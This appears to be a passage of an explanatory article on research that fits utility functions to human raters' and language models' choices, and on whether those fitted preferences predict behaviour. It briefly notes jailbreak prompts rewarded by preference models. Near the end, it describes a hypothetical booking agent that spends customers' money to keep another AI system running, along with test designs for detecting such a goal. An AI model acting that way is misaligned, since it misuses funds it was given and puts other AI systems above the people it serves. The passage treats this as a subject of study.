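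The ranking matches the responses' average value to raters if raters differ only by random noise that is much the same for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method is guaranteed to recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

They also tested a real dataset, in which raters had chosen the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They then scored answers to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmful answer scored higher for 52% of these prompts when the scores were fitted to the helpfulness data, 4% when they were fitted to the harmlessness data, and 25% when they were fitted to both. A company that assumed all the choices came from one scale of value would not have expected the combined scores to fail so often.

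Siththaranjan and colleagues then fitted a range of possible scores to each response and ranked responses by a score near the bottom of the range. In their best version, this reduced the failures from 25% to 13% and lowered accuracy about helpfulness by only two percentage points. Fitting a range didn't help by itself, as the same version failed 32% of the time when it didn't rank responses by the low score.

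### Errors in the model of human choice

Raters also make mistakes, and misunderstanding how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this problem for programs that infer a person's goals from a series of actions. Many of these programs assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how well the person can do after taking it and β is how reliably she picks the better action. With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. People don't really choose this way, so the model is misspecified.

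Some errors are harmless because they don't change the ranking. If the people who chose A 60% of the time had a β of 2, the gap between A and B would be 0.20 instead of 0.41, but all the other gaps would halve too.

A mistake about how much people discount the future is more serious. Suppose a woman values any reward next year at 0.90 of the same reward now, but an observer assumes 0.91. She usually chooses option A, a reward of 1 now, over option B, which brings her nothing. He might explain her choices by supposing that B brings her nothing, or that it brings her a reward of 910 now and a loss of 1,000 next year. At his assumed rate, B is worth 0 on either explanation, since 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so both fit her behaviour equally well. But at her real rate, the second explanation makes B worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10, which is more than the 1 she gets from A. If he accepts that explanation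 and later uses her real rate to choose for her, he will choose B, which brings her nothing.

Skalse and Abate prove that errors of this kind are possible however close the assumed rate is to the real one. The same is true of mistakes about what people's actions lead to, however small. Tiny errors in the record of what people do can also reverse the inferred ranking, for example if somebody chooses A over B 50.5% of the time but is recorded as choosing it 49.5% of the time.

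These proofs show which errors are possible but don't measure how often they occur. An observer who knows that the second option can't bring 910 will reject the strange explanation. Skalse and Abate accept that such knowledge, if correct, may prevent some of the errors. Reversing an almost even choice also does little damage if the person really is almost indifferent, but it could do a lot if she chose almost at random because she was tired. The choice of false model also matters. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that a model with random errors tolerates many kinds of misspecification, while one that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates none.

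In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that preferences adequately represent what people value, so a better model of choice wouldn't satisfy them. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A pharmacist, for example, has to mention a drug's danger to heart patients even if most customers would rather not hear about it. On this view, a company can use raters' scores to predict what people will choose, but it needs some other reason to let those scores determine what its chatbot says.

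Some developers now ask a language model to turn a person's description of her preferences into numbers, which raises the same problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable scale in dollars can reproduce the averages of these numbers. On such a scale, if a direct flight is worth $80 more than a one-stop flight, and a one-stop flight is worth $60 more than a two-stop flight, then the direct flight must be worth $140 more than the two-stop flight. The paper reports that the judgements were not consistent with each other.

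### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) treated language models themselves as the choosers. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to indicate which outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the two outcomes in both orders.

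They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a range of utilities in the shape of a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ², and sets the chance that a system chooses x over y at

Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(0.6), or 73%. If both variances are 2, it falls to Φ(0.3), or 62%. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but doesn't give each outcome its own variance.

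The fitted utilities predicted held-back choices better for more capable systems, as measured by a standard exam of general knowledge. The largest systems had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. They also came closer than smaller ones to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest systems gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

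Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". But more capable systems are also better at understanding questions, which could explain part of the trend. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the systems' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger systems. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the systems use that information when they act.

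The paper's best-known claim is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The figure comes from fitting a curve, U = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country. Suppose that a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, saving ten Americans then has the same utility as saving one Japanese person. If a were 2, the same difference in b would give a ratio of only about three to one. All GPT-4o did was answer "A" or "B" to many questions, and the ratio follows from those answers only if the curve and the utilities describe them well.

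### How much the answers depend on the question

Mazeika's group tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed with how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options and put the questions in the middle of programming tasks. The utilities from all these versions agreed closely.

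The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". They average over the two orders, which gives each outcome an even chance of being chosen, and the resulting utilities predict other choices better. Averaging makes sense for ranking outcomes, but someone who asks GPT-4o such a question once should expect it to answer "A", rather than expect either answer with equal probability.

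*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports larger effects. In its tests with survey questions about values, changing only the order of the possible answers or the form of the reply often shifted a system's answers by more than human cultures differ from one another. When GPT-4o could give a neutral answer to questions about saving lives, it consistently valued people of different nationalities equally. Someone else reran Mazeika's test with a reworded question and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities were much weaker.

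Both sets of results could be right. Mazeika's 500 outcomes include an asteroid hitting the earth, which is likely to rank near the bottom whatever the wording. Two rankings can therefore agree closely overall and still disagree about the outcomes in the middle, or about two nationalities. A high correlation across all 500 outcomes is weak evidence about nationalities in particular, so claims about them need a separate check.

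Newer studies also find that the wording of a question affects the preferences a model shows. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares 50 ways of asking a language model to choose. The same feature could make a model more likely to choose an item under one wording and less likely under another, and chance could not explain the differences. Wordings that called for a decision or a judgement produced stronger preferences than wordings about beauty or psychology.

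A language model can also play different characters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers told one system to be evil, lazy or contrary, among other things, and fitted separate utilities to each character's choices among 6,000 tasks. No two characters' utilities had a correlation above 0.51, and the evil character's were negatively correlated with those of several others. Each character's favourite and least favourite tasks largely fit its description. So one system can have several sets of preferences, and a utility function fitted to its choices may describe only the character it was playing.

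### Replications on newer systems

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven recent systems, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and also found a good fit. They fitted separate utilities for outcomes about religions, countries, animals and government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

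*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar consistency in choices between investments. The systems' preferences were transitive and continuous, or very nearly so, though systems from different companies chose quite different portfolios from the same options. This supports treating them as having stable attitudes to risk, at least when they choose investments.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the Bradley–Terry model to even newer systems, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Each system chooses between famous people, companies or countries, and the dashboard converts the results into chess-style Elo ratings. The gap of 0.41 from the headache example would be 70 Elo points. The questions differ considerably, with one about whom the system would work for and another about whom it cares about more. The system has to answer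 without reasoning at length first, and a refusal doesn't count for either side. Suppose a system refused to choose between two countries 90 times out of 100, and chose the same country in six of the other ten. The fitted gap would again be 0.41, although "mostly refuses to choose" would describe its behaviour better.

If utilities fitted to some of an AI system's choices accurately predict choices left out of the fitting, that is evidence that they will predict more choices of the same kind. The utilities fitted to GPT-5.4 mini predict 92% of its choices between policies, so a researcher can reasonably use them to predict its next one if she asks in the same way. She needs more evidence to expect the same ranking to guide what the system does when nobody asks it to choose.

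### From answers to actions

Zhou and Ackerman looked for some of that evidence. They gave each system writing tasks, such as an essay or a translation, and presented them as competitions in which a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the system's entry won. They picked one outcome from the top third of the system's ranking and one from the bottom third, and had the system write an entry for each. Three other language models, which weren't told about the prizes, judged which entry was better.

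If the rankings motivated the systems, entries written for a preferred outcome should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the size of the gap in utility made no difference. The systems did no better work when the prize was saving a thousand people than when no prize was stated. Letting them reason before writing an essay didn't change this.

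The systems could have written better entries, and the judges would have noticed. Entries written after an appeal stressing how important it was to do well won 77% of the time against entries written without one. Telling a system that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also raised its win rate, to 61%. When winning would pay for something harmful, the win rate fell to 40.5%. So consequences can affect how well these systems write, but their measured preferences between countries or policies didn't predict this effect.

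This is strong evidence against one use of the rankings but weaker evidence about agents, because an agent can act on a preference by choosing which tasks to do rather than by doing some of them better. A hotel clerk may write equally good letters to every guest and still give her favourites the best rooms. Zhou and Ackerman also note that they didn't test the most advanced systems and that results might differ in other situations.

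In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), an AI system worked on a task that would lead to a donation, and how long it persisted depended on who would receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which systems' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to standard preference questions with moves in games. The systems seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment when answering the questions than when playing.

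Researchers can also change a ranking and see what else changes. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small language model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. But when they asked open questions, it gave the answer with the highest utility 30% of the time, down from 37%. The retraining worked well on the kind of question it used, but the researchers only asked the model questions and did not test whether it would act differently as an agent.

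Suppose a company worries that its flight-booking agent values the survival of other AI systems above customers' money, because the agent's answers to forced choices suggest this. To find out whether the agent has that goal, the company could give it long tasks in which it has a chance to spend customers' money on keeping another system running, with no instruction that mentions the possibility. The company should vary only what is at stake, as Zhou and Ackerman did, to see whether the agent takes the chance more often when its ranking predicts that it will. It should then retrain the agent to change the ranking and check whether the behaviour changes too. The tests should have no obvious signs that they are tests, and they should use the instructions the agent will have in use, since a different character may have different preferences.

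If the agent spent the money only when the system it could save ranked highly, and found another way when the company blocked the first, that would be good evidence of a goal. If it never did this, the company would have some reassurance about situations like the ones it tested. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) notes that language models trained to imitate people didn't appear to maximise anything, but warns that newer training, which rewards correct answers to hard problems, may move them away from human-like goals. The company would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever it changed how it trained the agent.
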